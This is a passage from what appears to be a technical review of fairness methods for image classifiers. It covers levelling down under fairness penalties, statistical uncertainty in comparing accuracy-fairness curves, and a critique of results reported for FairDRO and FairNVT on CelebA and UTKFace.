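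The rarest result was what people usually mean by a trade-off, where the better-served group does worse and the other group does better. These counts probably understate the harm, because the benchmark's selection rule picked a model that helped both groups on the validation images whenever it could find one. A developer who instead picked the model with the smallest gap between groups would likely get worse results. The validation result was also a poor predictor of the test result, and the two matched in only 49 of the 90 cases.

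RandAugment accounts for seven of the 29 successes, one on each of the seven datasets. It randomly rotates, shifts and otherwise distorts the training images, and uses no group labels. On CelebA, though, its gain for the less accurate group was 0.1 points, too small to distinguish from chance.

### Why a penalty may have nothing to correct

Zietlow and colleagues explain their results by splitting each group's expected error into noise, bias and variance. Noise is disagreement between labels for the same image. Bias is the error in the prediction that networks most often make when trained on different samples of images. Variance is the extra error that comes from having one particular sample. Leaving out some weighting constants, the gap between the groups' error rates is

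gap = | (noise + bias + variance for women) − (noise + bias + variance for men) |

A simple model cannot fit all its training data, so noise and bias dominate its error. Both show up as training errors, which a penalty computed on the training set can rebalance between groups. A large image network can fit its training set almost perfectly. CelebA has one label per image, so Zietlow and colleagues set noise to zero, and they argue that bias also disappears. That leaves only the difference in variance between groups, which appears on new images.

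Suppose a network misclassifies 0.3% of women and 0.5% of men in training, but 7% and 11% in new photographs (invented figures). The gap is 4 points on the new photographs but only 0.2 points in training, so a penalty based on training errors has almost no gap to reduce. Delaney and colleagues' decision tree had this problem.

Almost anything that damages a network can narrow its error-based gap, because constant and random classifiers have no such gap. Zietlow and colleagues suggest noisy gradients, unsuitable artificial images and early stopping as possible causes of the narrowing, but they did not test these separately.

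### When worst-group accuracy and the gap disagree

If the problem is poor performance on new images, more varied training images should help. Zietlow and colleagues built a method on this idea. After each training step, the method finds the group with the lowest accuracy on held-out images. A generative network then blends a few similar faces from that group, all with the same target label, into a new face for the training set.

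The tests covered 32 CelebA attributes, once with men and women as the groups and once with the four combinations of gender and attribute label. With four groups, the worst-group accuracy is the lowest of men's and women's separate true positive and true negative rates.

| Groups and training images | Method | Accuracy | Worst-group accuracy | Equal opportunity gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two groups, 10,000 | Untreated | 89.41% | 85.68% | 23.18 points |
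| Two groups, 10,000 | Artificial faces | 89.57% | 85.93% | 25.00 points |
| Four cells, 160,000 | Untreated | 87.37% | 61.74% | 21.99 points |
| Four cells, 160,000 | Artificial faces | 85.77% | 68.06% | 12.27 points |

With two groups, accuracy for the worse-served group rose by a quarter of a point, but the gap between the groups grew by nearly two points. A reader who looked only at the gap would reject a model that was slightly more accurate for the worse-served group.

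The blond-hair attribute suggests how this can happen. In *Re-weighting Based Group Fairness Regularization via Classwise Robust Optimization*, Jung, Park and colleagues (2023) count 1,567 blond men in their CelebA data and 67,054 men with other hair, so labeling every man "not blond" would be 98% accurate. The worst-group accuracy for this attribute was only 92%, so the worst-served group was almost certainly women. The method would then generate more women's faces, even though the network probably misclassifies blond men most often.

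Splitting the data into four cells removes this problem, because blond men become their own group. The worst cell gained more than six points and the gap nearly halved, while overall accuracy fell by 1.6 points, so this trade did help the worst-served group.

Zietlow and colleagues recommend judging a model by its worst-group accuracy. This measure would have revealed the problem with all seven treatments in their comparison, but it would not distinguish V from W, whose group accuracies are identical. The lowest true positive rate across groups would distinguish them. However, a classifier that labels everyone "smiling" maximises that rate, so it needs to be reported with the false positive rate.

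The artificial faces also raised worst-group accuracy less than ordinary augmentation did. On the 13 attributes, RandAugment alone raised it from 89.15% to 90.17%, and adding artificial faces raised it further to 90.33%. These figures are each network's best on held-out images during training, so they are somewhat inflated.

### Testing the explanation

Recording only one label per image hides disagreement between annotators. The 13 attributes include high cheekbones and narrow eyes, on which Wu and colleagues' annotators often disagreed. If a test image has the wrong label, most networks will give the sensible answer, which will be counted as an error. By the definitions above, that error is bias, even if every network fitted its own training set perfectly. Part of the test gap could therefore come from differences in label quality between men's and women's photographs, and more training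 images would not reduce that part.

The assumption of near-zero training error is also only roughly true. Zietlow and colleagues acknowledge that random distortions make training images harder to fit, though they say training error still stays far below test error. Their penalty also cannot have stayed close to zero throughout training, because it lowered the average true positive rate by 14 points. It must have acted before the network fitted the data, or kept it from doing so.

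More data did not help the worst cell either. With four cells and no treatment, worst-group accuracy was 62.2% after training on 10,000 images and 61.7% after training on 160,000. The network's bias towards the more common label in each group is a more likely main cause of these errors than variance. Sixteen times as many images should have reduced errors caused mainly by variance, but extra images with the same mix of labels do not change the bias.

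Simple models that cannot memorise their training data can also lose performance without any compensating gain. In *Fairness-Informed Pareto Optimization*, Tanji, Vaiter and Laguel (2026) trained logistic regressions on census employment records and gradually increased a fairness penalty. The models moved away from the Pareto frontier of men's and women's losses, so another model would have served one group better without serving the other worse. Minimising a weighted sum of the two groups' losses is guaranteed to stay on that frontier under mild conditions, but adding a fairness penalty removes the guarantee. Their penalty targeted unequal treatment of individuals, so the result may not fully apply to the gaps used here.

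Levelling down can happen even when thresholds are chosen on held-out data. Tomar (2025), in *What Must a Fairness Audit Report When Demographic Data Is Incomplete?*, fitted logistic regressions to four census prediction tasks, then chose group thresholds for equalized odds on held-out records. Overall accuracy fell by 13.3 points, and so did accuracy in the worst-off group defined by race and sex. Balanced accuracy fell by 5.7 points overall and 3.2 in the worst-off group.

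Equalized odds explains much of this because it requires every group to have the same true and false positive rates. The shared pair of rates has to be one that the hardest group to classify can reach, so the easier groups' rates have to get worse to match it. When thresholds narrowed a race or sex gap, accuracy stayed within a point of the untreated model in only 1.7% of cases. In those cases, results for the combined race-and-sex groups got worse 62% of the time, compared with 55% when Tomar reran the untreated model with a new seed, a difference that could be chance. The clear damage was therefore in models that had already lost a lot of accuracy.

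Zietlow and colleagues are probably right that a penalty on the training set is a poor way to correct errors on new images. But their explanation accounts for only some of the levelling down, and collecting more data may not fix the rest.

### FairDRO and blond hair

Jung and colleagues report an apparent counterexample. Their method, FairDRO, gives more weight during training to whichever group has the higher error among images with the same target label. On CelebA, with blond hair as the target and men and women as the groups, FairDRO had higher accuracy and a much smaller gap between the groups than the baseline.

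"Accuracy" here means the average of the accuracies in the four cells, so blond men count for a quarter of the score although they are about 1% of the images. The baseline also gave each cell equal weight in training. Jung and colleagues chose this measure because one cell is so rare. They acknowledge that it can hide losses in large groups, so accuracy over all images might well have fallen.

The choice has a useful side effect. With two groups, the lower of their two rates for a given label is the average of the pair minus half the difference between them. Averaging over both labels gives

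mean of the lower rates = four-cell accuracy − (equalized odds gap / 2)

Adding half the gap instead gives the mean of the higher rates, so these results reveal who gained.

| Method | Four-cell accuracy | Equalized odds gap | Mean of lower rates | Mean of higher rates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 85.8% | 14.2 points | 78.7% | 92.9% |
| FairDRO | 88.0% | 2.6 points | 86.7% | 89.2% |
| MFD, which learns from a teacher network | 91.0% | 4.4 points | 88.8% | 93.2% |
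| PL, which adjusts λ to meet a limit | 83.2% | 1.5 points | 82.5% | 84.0% |

FairDRO raised the lower rates by 8 points and reduced the higher ones by about 4, a real transfer that agrees with the four-cell result of Zietlow and colleagues. PL has the smallest gap, and its higher rates fell by 9 points. MFD has a larger gap than FairDRO, but both its lower and higher rates are better, so it would be the better choice for the worse-served group. FairDRO's accuracy varied by 1.6 points between runs, so its difference from MFD is less certain than its difference from the baseline.

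FairDRO can still level down because it allows negative weights, which reward the network for making mistakes on the better-served group. Jung and colleagues tested FairDRO with and without negative weights on four other datasets. On census incomes, negative weights cut the equalized odds gap from 5.8 points to 2.0, but they also lowered accuracy in the worst cell from 77.4% to 75.6%, below the untreated model's 76.9%. They did not raise worst-cell accuracy on any of the four datasets.

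### Demographic parity

Zietlow and colleagues limit their argument to fairness measures that a perfect classifier satisfies. This excludes demographic parity. If base rates differ between groups, even a network that fits its training set perfectly violates demographic parity, so the penalty remains nonzero.

Whether closing that gap helps anyone depends partly on what a positive prediction does for the person in the picture. In the comparison by Tan and colleagues, one penalty reduced the demographic parity gap for wavy hair from 33 points to 7, but the two groups' accuracies fell by about 6 and 7 points. If positive predictions brought some benefit, the group that received more of them might still have gained.

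Levelling down is possible by that standard too. Starting from positive rates of 51% for women and 35% for men, a developer can reach a gap of 4 points by raising the men's rate to 47%, or by lowering the women's to 39%, which helps nobody. Something like the second happened in online advertising when Meta, under a legal settlement, introduced a system to reduce demographic differences in who sees certain ads. *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery* (2025) found that the system improved the settlement's compliance metrics but raised advertisers' costs, so the ads for opportunities reached fewer people. It recommends that future regulation address levelling down explicitly.

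### When is levelling down acceptable?

Strict egalitarians value equality for its own sake, so they consider a smaller gap an improvement even if nobody benefits. *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning* (2023) points out that the usual group measures fit this view, because they score equality between groups regardless of each group's welfare. Most developers who adopt such a measure probably don't mean to take that position.

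The case against lowering any group's accuracy for the sake of fairness is clearest in medicine. Tan, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Achieving Fairness Without Harm via Selective Demographic Experts*, argue that a less accurate diagnosis for any group conflicts with a doctor's duties to do good and avoid harm. Their method trains a specialised model for each group and uses it only if it beats the ordinary model for that group on validation images. This prevents harm on those images, but the 49 matches in 90 comparisons are a reason for caution about new images. The method also requires knowing each patient's group.

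When a classifier is used to fill a fixed number of places, selecting fewer people from one group helps the other by freeing places for it. Tagging smiles in a photo library has no such limit, so missing more smiling women doesn't help the men.

Readers often cannot tell whether any of this has happened. For example, *Cauchy-Schwarz Fairness Regularizer* (2025) highlights a 97% reduction in the demographic parity gap and a 99% reduction in the equal opportunity gap between younger and older people on CelebA, with a small loss of accuracy. Those figures could describe a model like V or W. Readers could tell which if papers gave each group's true and false positive rates at every point, and any developer who has calculated the gap already has those rates.

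When there are many groups, a single score can summarize whether the worst-served ones benefit. *Adaptive Calibration for Fair and Performant Facial Recognition* (2026) ranks the groups from worst to best served before treatment, then counts how many in a row improve, starting with the worst served. The score is zero if the worst-served group gets worse, even if the gap between groups narrows.

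## When does one published curve beat another?

A paper that proposes a new fairness method usually plots its curve next to those of older methods and claims success if the new curve lies closer to the corner where accuracy and fairness are both high. The gap between two curves may come from the methods themselves, but it may also come from the test images, random variation in training, or the number of settings tried for each method.

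### Error from the test images

A test set is a sample, so a classifier's measured accuracy differs somewhat from its accuracy on all similar photographs. Hoeffding's inequality limits this difference without assuming anything about the classifier. With n independent test images, the true rate lies within

margin = √( ln(2/α) / (2n) )

of the measured rate with a probability of at least 1 − α. For 95% confidence, α is 0.05. CelebA's 19,962 test images then give a margin of 0.0096, or about 1 point of accuracy.

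True positive rates have much larger margins because each is computed from only one cell. The smallest cell in common use is probably blond men. Jung and colleagues' counts put about 2.3% of the men in CelebA in this cell, which suggests roughly 190 in the test set. The other cell sizes in this table are also estimates, calculated from the base rates given earlier. The last column assumes a true rate of 80% and uses the normal approximation, which is less cautious than Hoeffding's inequality.

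| Rate | Test images | Hoeffding margin | Normal margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on all images | 19,962 | 1.0 points | 0.6 points |
| True positive rate, smiling men | about 3,350 | 2.3 points | 1.4 points |
| True positive rate, wavy-haired men | about 1,170 | 4.0 points | 2.3 points |
| True positive rate, older people labelled attractive | about 700 | 5.1 points | 3.0 points |
| True positive rate, blond men | about 190 | 9.9 points | 5.7 points |

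A fairness gap is the difference between two estimated rates, so its uncertainty includes the error in both. For wavy hair, the margin of error on the equal opportunity gap between men and women is about 2.5 points under the normal approximation.

These margins may still be too small, because both formulas assume independent images and the test set contains many photographs of the same people, only about a thousand celebrities in all. If a classifier were always right or always wrong about all of a person's photographs, the Hoeffding margin on accuracy would be 4.3 points. Smiles change from one photograph to the next, so the margin for smiling is probably much closer to 1 point. Noses change less, so the margin for a nose attribute is probably larger.

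Testing two methods on the same images makes the comparison more precise, because an unusually hard set of photographs lowers the accuracy of both. The difference in accuracy then depends only on the images where the two classifiers disagree. As an invented example, suppose both are 93% accurate and disagree on 4% of the images. Under a normal approximation, the margin of error on the difference is about 0.3 percentage points, compared with 0.5 if each had its own test set of the same size. Two curves copied from papers that used different splits lack this advantage.

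### Confidence intervals for the best curve

Taufiq and colleagues use such margins to put limits on the best curve, which gives the smallest gap that a model of the chosen type can have at any required accuracy. Their method needs a calibration set of images that were not used in training and have both target and group labels. On CelebA they set aside 10% of the data for this set. They measure the accuracy and gap of their single loss-conditional network on these images at many values of λ.

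In an invented example, the network at one λ has a measured accuracy of 91% (±1 point) and a gap of 8 points (±2 points).

- **Upper limit on the best gap.** The network's true accuracy is probably at least 90%, and its true gap is probably at most 10 points. The network is then itself an example of a model with 90% accuracy and a gap of 10 points or less, so the best possible gap at 90% accuracy is at most 10. If each statement has 97.5% confidence, the conclusion has at least 95%.
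- **Lower limit on the best gap.** The true accuracy is probably at most 92%, and the true gap is probably at least 6 points. If no model could beat this network, the best gap at 92% accuracy would be at least 6 points. But a better model might have the same accuracy and a smaller gap, so the lower limit has to be 6 − Δ, where Δ is the network's distance from the best curve.

The upper limit holds no matter how badly the network was trained, though a poor network makes it less useful. The lower limit depends on Δ, which is unknown.

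To estimate Δ, Taufiq and colleagues train a few ordinary networks at random values of λ. If any of these beats the single network's curve, they take the largest difference as Δ and move the whole lower limit down by that amount. With two extra networks, this changed only two of their twelve curves, both on census income data. But the extra networks use the same kind of model and the same penalty as the first, so if all the networks fall short of the best curve for the same reason, the estimate of Δ will be too small.

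The adjustment sometimes appears to fail. In one table for the reoffending records, 80% of the separately trained networks lie below the lower limit, whether the adjustment used two extra networks or five. According to the accompanying text, the single network did better than the separate ones, so the 80% may be a misprint.

In a test on artificial data, where the best curve was known, all four kinds of interval that the researchers tried contained that curve for all three gaps. On CelebA, every kind except Hoeffding's was already informative with 1,000 calibration images.

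The guarantee covers one value of λ at a time. With forty values at 95% confidence each, about two intervals could be expected to miss the true value. Replacing α with α/40 in Hoeffding's formula extends the guarantee to all forty points on the curve at once and makes every margin only about 1.4 times as wide.

The researchers also tried the method on CelebA with only 50 images that had group labels and 2,500 that didn't. When they filled in the missing labels with a gender classifier that was less than 90% accurate, the intervals were very inaccurate. To correct this, they used the 50 labelled images to estimate how far the gap based on predicted gender differs from the true gap, then adjusted the estimate from the other 2,500. The corrected intervals were wider but contained the measured curves.

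### Which methods fell short on CelebA

A model above the upper limit is probably suboptimal, meaning another model of the same type could be as accurate with a smaller gap. Taufiq and colleagues checked six other methods this way, with smiling as the target and men and women as the groups. The table shows the share of each method's models that fell above the limit.

| Method | Demographic parity | Equal opportunity | Equalized odds |
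|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | 82% | 73% | 73% |
| Randomised thresholds, set after training | 44% | 55% | 29% |
| Penalty on the logarithm of the scores | 0% | 27% | 27% |
| Penalty on the raw outputs | 12% | 3% | 3% |
| Penalty on a smoothed estimate of the gap | 0% | 9% | 0% |
| λ sweep with the soft gap | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The λ sweep's perfect record is less impressive than it looks, because the sweep used the same penalty as the network that set the limits. Adversarial training's poor record is more informative, and it agrees with the scattered results Han and colleagues got with that method.

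Taufiq and colleagues calculated these shares as if each model's measured accuracy and gap were exact. In a second check, they flagged a model only if its best plausible accuracy and gap were still above the limit. Averaged over all datasets and gaps, the flagged share dropped from 45% to 20% for adversarial training and from 35% to 23% for randomised thresholds. The second check therefore removed more than half of the flags against adversarial training, although the researchers describe the results as similar.

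The lower limit failed in two cases on CelebA. For equal opportunity, 15% of the models with a penalty on the raw outputs had smaller gaps than the limit allowed. For demographic parity, 5% of the models with a penalty on the logarithm of the scores did. Some of these models may have had small gaps on the test images by chance, but the estimate of Δ may also have been too small. All of these limits apply to a small network with two convolutional layers, so a larger network could beat them without showing that they are wrong.

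### Luck in training

More test images don't remove the variation between training runs. Han and colleagues trained a smile classifier without a fairness penalty ten times, and its fairness gap had a standard deviation of 1.1 points. If two equally good methods both varied this much, the gaps from single runs of each would often differ by 2 points and occasionally by 3.

Averaging over several runs helps. The standard error of the difference between two averages is

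√( (s₁² + s₂²) / r )

where s₁ and s₂ are the standard deviations of the two methods and r is the number of runs of each. With a standard deviation of 1.1 points for both, the 95% margin on the difference is 1.8 points for three runs and 1.0 for ten. In practice three runs are worse than this, because the researchers also have to estimate the standard deviations from the same three runs. This raises the margin to about 2.5 points. Many published differences between fairness methods are smaller.

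### Keeping the best of many runs

Choosing the best result afterwards adds a bias that always points in the same direction. Suppose someone trains the same network many times, measures each gap on the test images and reports the smallest. If the gaps are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1.1 points, the reported gap will on average be too small by the following amounts:

| Number of runs | Bias in standard deviations | Bias in the gap |
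|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.85 | 0.9 points |
| 10 | 1.54 | 1.7 points |
| 20 | 1.87 | 2.1 points |
| 100 | 2.51 | 2.8 points |

Each point on a Pareto frontier is a model selected for doing well, so a frontier can show a trade-off where none exists. For example, 20 runs of one network with identical settings might have accuracies and fairness gaps that vary independently. If the runs are ranked from most to least accurate, the run in place k is on the frontier only if it has the smallest gap of the top k, which has probability 1/k. The expected number of runs on the frontier is therefore 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/20, or about 3.6. Joined by a line, these three or four points would look like a short trade-off curve, even though the differences between them are due to chance.

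The standard remedy is to choose the models on one set of images and report their results on another. Petrović, Nikolić and colleagues (2020), in *FAIR*, point out that building a Pareto front is a form of model selection. They train on one part of the data, pick the undominated models on a validation set and report those models' results on the test set. Their experiments use tables of personal records, not images.

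When a front is chosen on validation records and plotted with test results, it can include models that are clearly worse than others on it. On a set of German credit records, with only 150 people each for validation and testing, two adversarially trained models made it onto the front. In the test, one had an AUC of 0.547, barely better than random ranking, while the other had 0.766. The second model also had smaller demographic parity and equal opportunity gaps, and the same equalized odds gap. The first model presumably looked better on the validation records. Choosing the front on the test records would have left that model out and hidden how unreliable the choice was.

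Selecting a network on validation images gives a fair estimate for that network, but not for the method. Suppose half of the variance between runs comes from real differences between the networks and half from luck with the validation images. The best of 20 runs would look 2.1 points better than average on the validation images but would be about 1 point better on new ones. A developer who releases that network keeps the 1-point gain, while someone who trains the method again should expect only the average.

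The number of models tried with each method also matters when a single front combines several methods. Petrović and colleagues count a method as better if it supplies more of the points on the front. Their own method had four variants with eight settings each, which made up 32 of the 73 models, or 44%. On census incomes, it supplied 10 of the 20 points on the front, only slightly more than its share of the models. On hospital readmissions, it supplied all six points, which is much better evidence that the method is better, but on the German credit records with gender as the sensitive attribute, it supplied only one of 13.

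### When two curves cross

Sometimes one method is better at the accurate end and another at the fair end. Suppose method J produces one model with 93% accuracy and a 10-point gap, and another with 86% accuracy and a 6-point gap. Method K produces one with 90% accuracy and an 8-point gap, and another with 88% accuracy and a 2-point gap (all figures are invented). A developer who can accept a gap of 10 points or more should choose J's first model. If the limit is lower than 10 points but at least 2, the most accurate model that meets it is one of K's.

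Papers often summarize a curve with a single number. A common one is hypervolume, the area between the curve and a reference point with low accuracy and a large gap. For each limit on the gap, up to the reference gap, we take the most accurate model that meets the limit and subtract the reference accuracy from its accuracy. Adding up these differences over all the limits gives the hypervolume. With a reference point of 80% accuracy and a 12-point gap, J's first model is 13 points above the reference accuracy for limits from 10 to 12, and its second is 6 points above it for limits from 6 to 10. J's hypervolume is 2 × 13 + 4 × 6 = 50.

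| Reference point (illustrative) | J | K | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% accuracy, gap of 12 points | 50 | 88 | K |
| 80% accuracy, gap of 40 points | 414 | 368 | J |
| 50% accuracy, gap of 40 points | 1,434 | 1,508 | K |

Every row uses the same models. Moving the reference gap from 12 to 40 points adds a wide strip where only the highest accuracy counts, which favours J. Lowering the reference accuracy adds a strip where only the smallest gap counts, which favours K. Sakata and Fukuchi's scores for their threshold method are also hypervolumes, so they depend on the reference point too.

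If one curve is better everywhere, its hypervolume is never lower, but the plot already shows which curve is better. If the curves cross, comparing their accuracies at the largest fairness gap the application allows is more useful than comparing hypervolumes.

### FairNVT's curves and its table

FairNVT, from 2026, is a good paper to practise on because it reports a lot of detail. Tang and colleagues leave a pretrained vision transformer unchanged and train two small branches attached to it, one to learn the target and the other to learn the sensitive attribute. They add random noise to the second branch's output, and the final classifier receives both outputs. The training loss also penalises the soft demographic parity gap. The noise is still added after training, so the same photograph can get different predictions at different times.

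The paper draws its frontiers from the test results of models trained with different settings, keeping only the points that no other setting dominates. It uses the same test images to choose these points and to measure their accuracy and fairness, so the curves are too optimistic.

Reporting the best result from many settings probably makes the published results more optimistic for FairNVT than for its rivals. FairNVT's list of settings has at least 216 combinations for each learning rate, while its rivals' lists have between 3 and 16. The researchers may not have tried every combination. But if all settings were equally good, the best of 216 would look about 2.8 standard deviations better than average by chance, and the best of 12 only about 1.6.

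The main table makes a more careful comparison. It reports each method at the setting with the highest accuracy on the validation images, and gives the mean and standard deviation of three runs. This avoids choosing settings on the test images, but compares the methods only at the high-accuracy end of their curves. A rival method with a large gap in the table might have a much smaller one at slightly lower accuracy.

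### Smiling and wavy hair

For smiling, FairNVT clearly improves on FairViT. At the same accuracy, its demographic parity gap was 9.1 points, compared with 15.7 for FairViT, a difference of about six standard errors.

It's less clear that the noise is responsible. In single runs, the network with noise but no fairness penalty had a gap of 14.5 points or more. With the penalty but neither the noise nor the extra term that keeps the two branches different, the gap was 8.6 points and the accuracy 92.7%. This suggests that the penalty accounts for nearly all of the reduction in the gap and that the noise adds almost nothing. But the paper reports the same combination of parts again, with the setting chosen for accuracy, and there the gap is 14.4 points and the accuracy 92.2%, which suggests that the noise matters a lot. A plain λ sweep on the same network, with repeated runs, would settle the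 question, but the main table doesn't include one.

One fairness gap isn't enough to compare two curves, because a stronger penalty can narrow one gap while widening another. Raising the penalty's weight from 0.3 to 1 cut the demographic parity gap from 9.1 to 5.7 points but raised the equalized odds gap from 2.5 to 6.1 points. Accuracy fell by 1 point.

For wavy hair, FairNVT was 87.8% accurate, 2 points above the best rival. That is about seven standard errors, so the gain is very unlikely to be due to luck in training. According to the text, FairNVT also had the lowest equalized odds gap, but the table gives 17.1 points for FairNVT and 16.1 for ViT-FSCL, a rival based on contrastive learning. The claim is wrong, though the difference is too small to show that ViT-FSCL is fairer, because the standard deviation across its three runs was 2.6 points.

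### Gender on UTKFace

When the target was gender and the groups were people under and over 35, all six methods had accuracies between 95% and 98% and demographic parity gaps between 18 and 20 points. That such different methods had similar gaps suggests the gaps come from different base rates in the two age groups, since even a perfect classifier would reproduce the difference in the labels.

The table makes it possible to estimate that difference. If a classifier has the same true and false positive rates in both groups, then

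demographic parity gap = base-rate gap × (true positive rate − false positive rate)

The last factor equals twice the balanced accuracy minus 1. FairNVT nearly meets the condition, with an equalized odds gap of 0.9 points. Its balanced accuracy of 97.4% makes the factor 0.948, so the base-rate gap is about 18.2 / 0.948, or 19 points.

FairNVT has the smallest demographic parity gap of the six, but that gap is a weak basis for comparing the fairness of classifiers this accurate. Equalized odds gaps separate them better, ranging from 0.9 points for FairNVT to 5.9 for FairVPT.

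### Big noses and age

Big nose, with younger and older people as the groups, is the hardest of the four tasks in the main table.

| Method | Accuracy | Balanced accuracy | Demographic parity gap | Equalized odds gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No treatment | 81.2% | 67.9% | 30.8 points | 22.0 points |
| ViT-FSCL | 84.7% | 69.1% | 17.7 points | 11.5 points |
| FairViT | 84.6% | 71.9% | 24.5 points | 16.7 points |
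| FairVPT | 83.1% | 66.0% | 16.1 points | 11.0 points |
| FairNet | 84.2% | 68.0% | 21.0 points | 15.2 points |
| FairNVT | 83.4% | 71.5% | 22.9 points | 11.1 points |

Both ViT-FSCL and FairNet dominate FairNVT on accuracy and demographic parity, but neither does when balanced accuracy replaces accuracy. Whether FairNVT is competitive on this task, as the paper says, depends on which accuracy measure matters to the reader.

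If a fifth of the test images have the label, the accuracy and balanced accuracy figures imply that ViT-FSCL finds about 43% of the big noses and FairNVT about 52%, but that ViT-FSCL has fewer false alarms. Overall, ViT-FSCL predicts "big nose" for about 12.5% of faces and FairNVT for about 17%. A classifier that makes fewer positive predictions has less room for a gap in them between groups, and the two methods' gaps are roughly in proportion to their numbers of positive predictions. ViT-FSCL's smaller gap may therefore come mostly from predicting "big nose" less often.

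The size of FairNVT's own gap is also uncertain. The main table gives 22.9 points, with a standard deviation of 1.5 over three runs. To isolate the effect of the noise, Tang and colleagues later tested three times a single network trained with the best settings. Its accuracy was almost the same, at 83.2%, but its gap was 15.8 points. It can't be one of the three networks behind the main table, because no value in a set of three can lie more than about 1.2 standard deviations from their mean. The paper doesn't explain the 7-point difference, which is larger than the difference between FairNVT and ViT-FSCL.

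Batch size had an even larger effect. Training with batches of 128 instead of 256 lowered the gap to 12.3 points and accuracy to 82.0%. The researchers suggest that the predictions moved closer to random guessing, but balanced accuracy fell by less than a point, to 70.7%, and random guessing would score 50%. The smaller batch may instead have produced a different, perhaps better, trade-off between accuracy and fairness. Each batch size seems to have been run only once, so the difference could also be due to chance.

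### Eleven comparisons

An appendix adds seven more pairs of CelebA attributes, and some of its standard deviations can't be right. Tang and colleagues say they report absolute gaps, which are never negative. The standard deviation of three such numbers can be at most about 1.7 times their mean, which happens when two of them are zero. But for FairNet on eyeglasses, with men and women as the groups, the mean equal opportunity gap is 0.3 points and the standard deviation is 1.1. Two other entries in the appendix also exceed the limit.

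One likely explanation is that the researchers averaged signed differences. A run that favoured women by 1 point and another that favoured men by 1 point would then average to zero, even though both runs were unfair. If so, the smallest gaps in these tables are too small, both for FairNVT and for its rivals. The large demographic parity gaps are more reliable, because the difference almost certainly had the same sign in every run.

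Taking the reported means for accuracy and demographic parity at face value, the eleven pairs in the two tables divide as follows:

| FairNVT compared with all the other methods | Pairs |
|---|---|
| Dominates every one of them | 3 |
| Neither dominates all of them nor is dominated | 7 |
| At least one of them dominates it | 1 |

The three wins are in predicting smiling and "mouth slightly open", both with men and women as the groups, and in predicting gender on UTKFace. In most of the seven mixed cases, FairNVT is the most accurate method but another has a smaller gap. For example, when predicting "mouth slightly open" with younger and older people as the groups, FairNVT is 94.0% accurate with a gap of 4.6 points, and FairNet is 93.3% accurate with a gap of 0.9 points. A developer who needs a gap below 2 points would choose FairNet from that table, unless another setting of FairNVT is more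 accurate within that limit.
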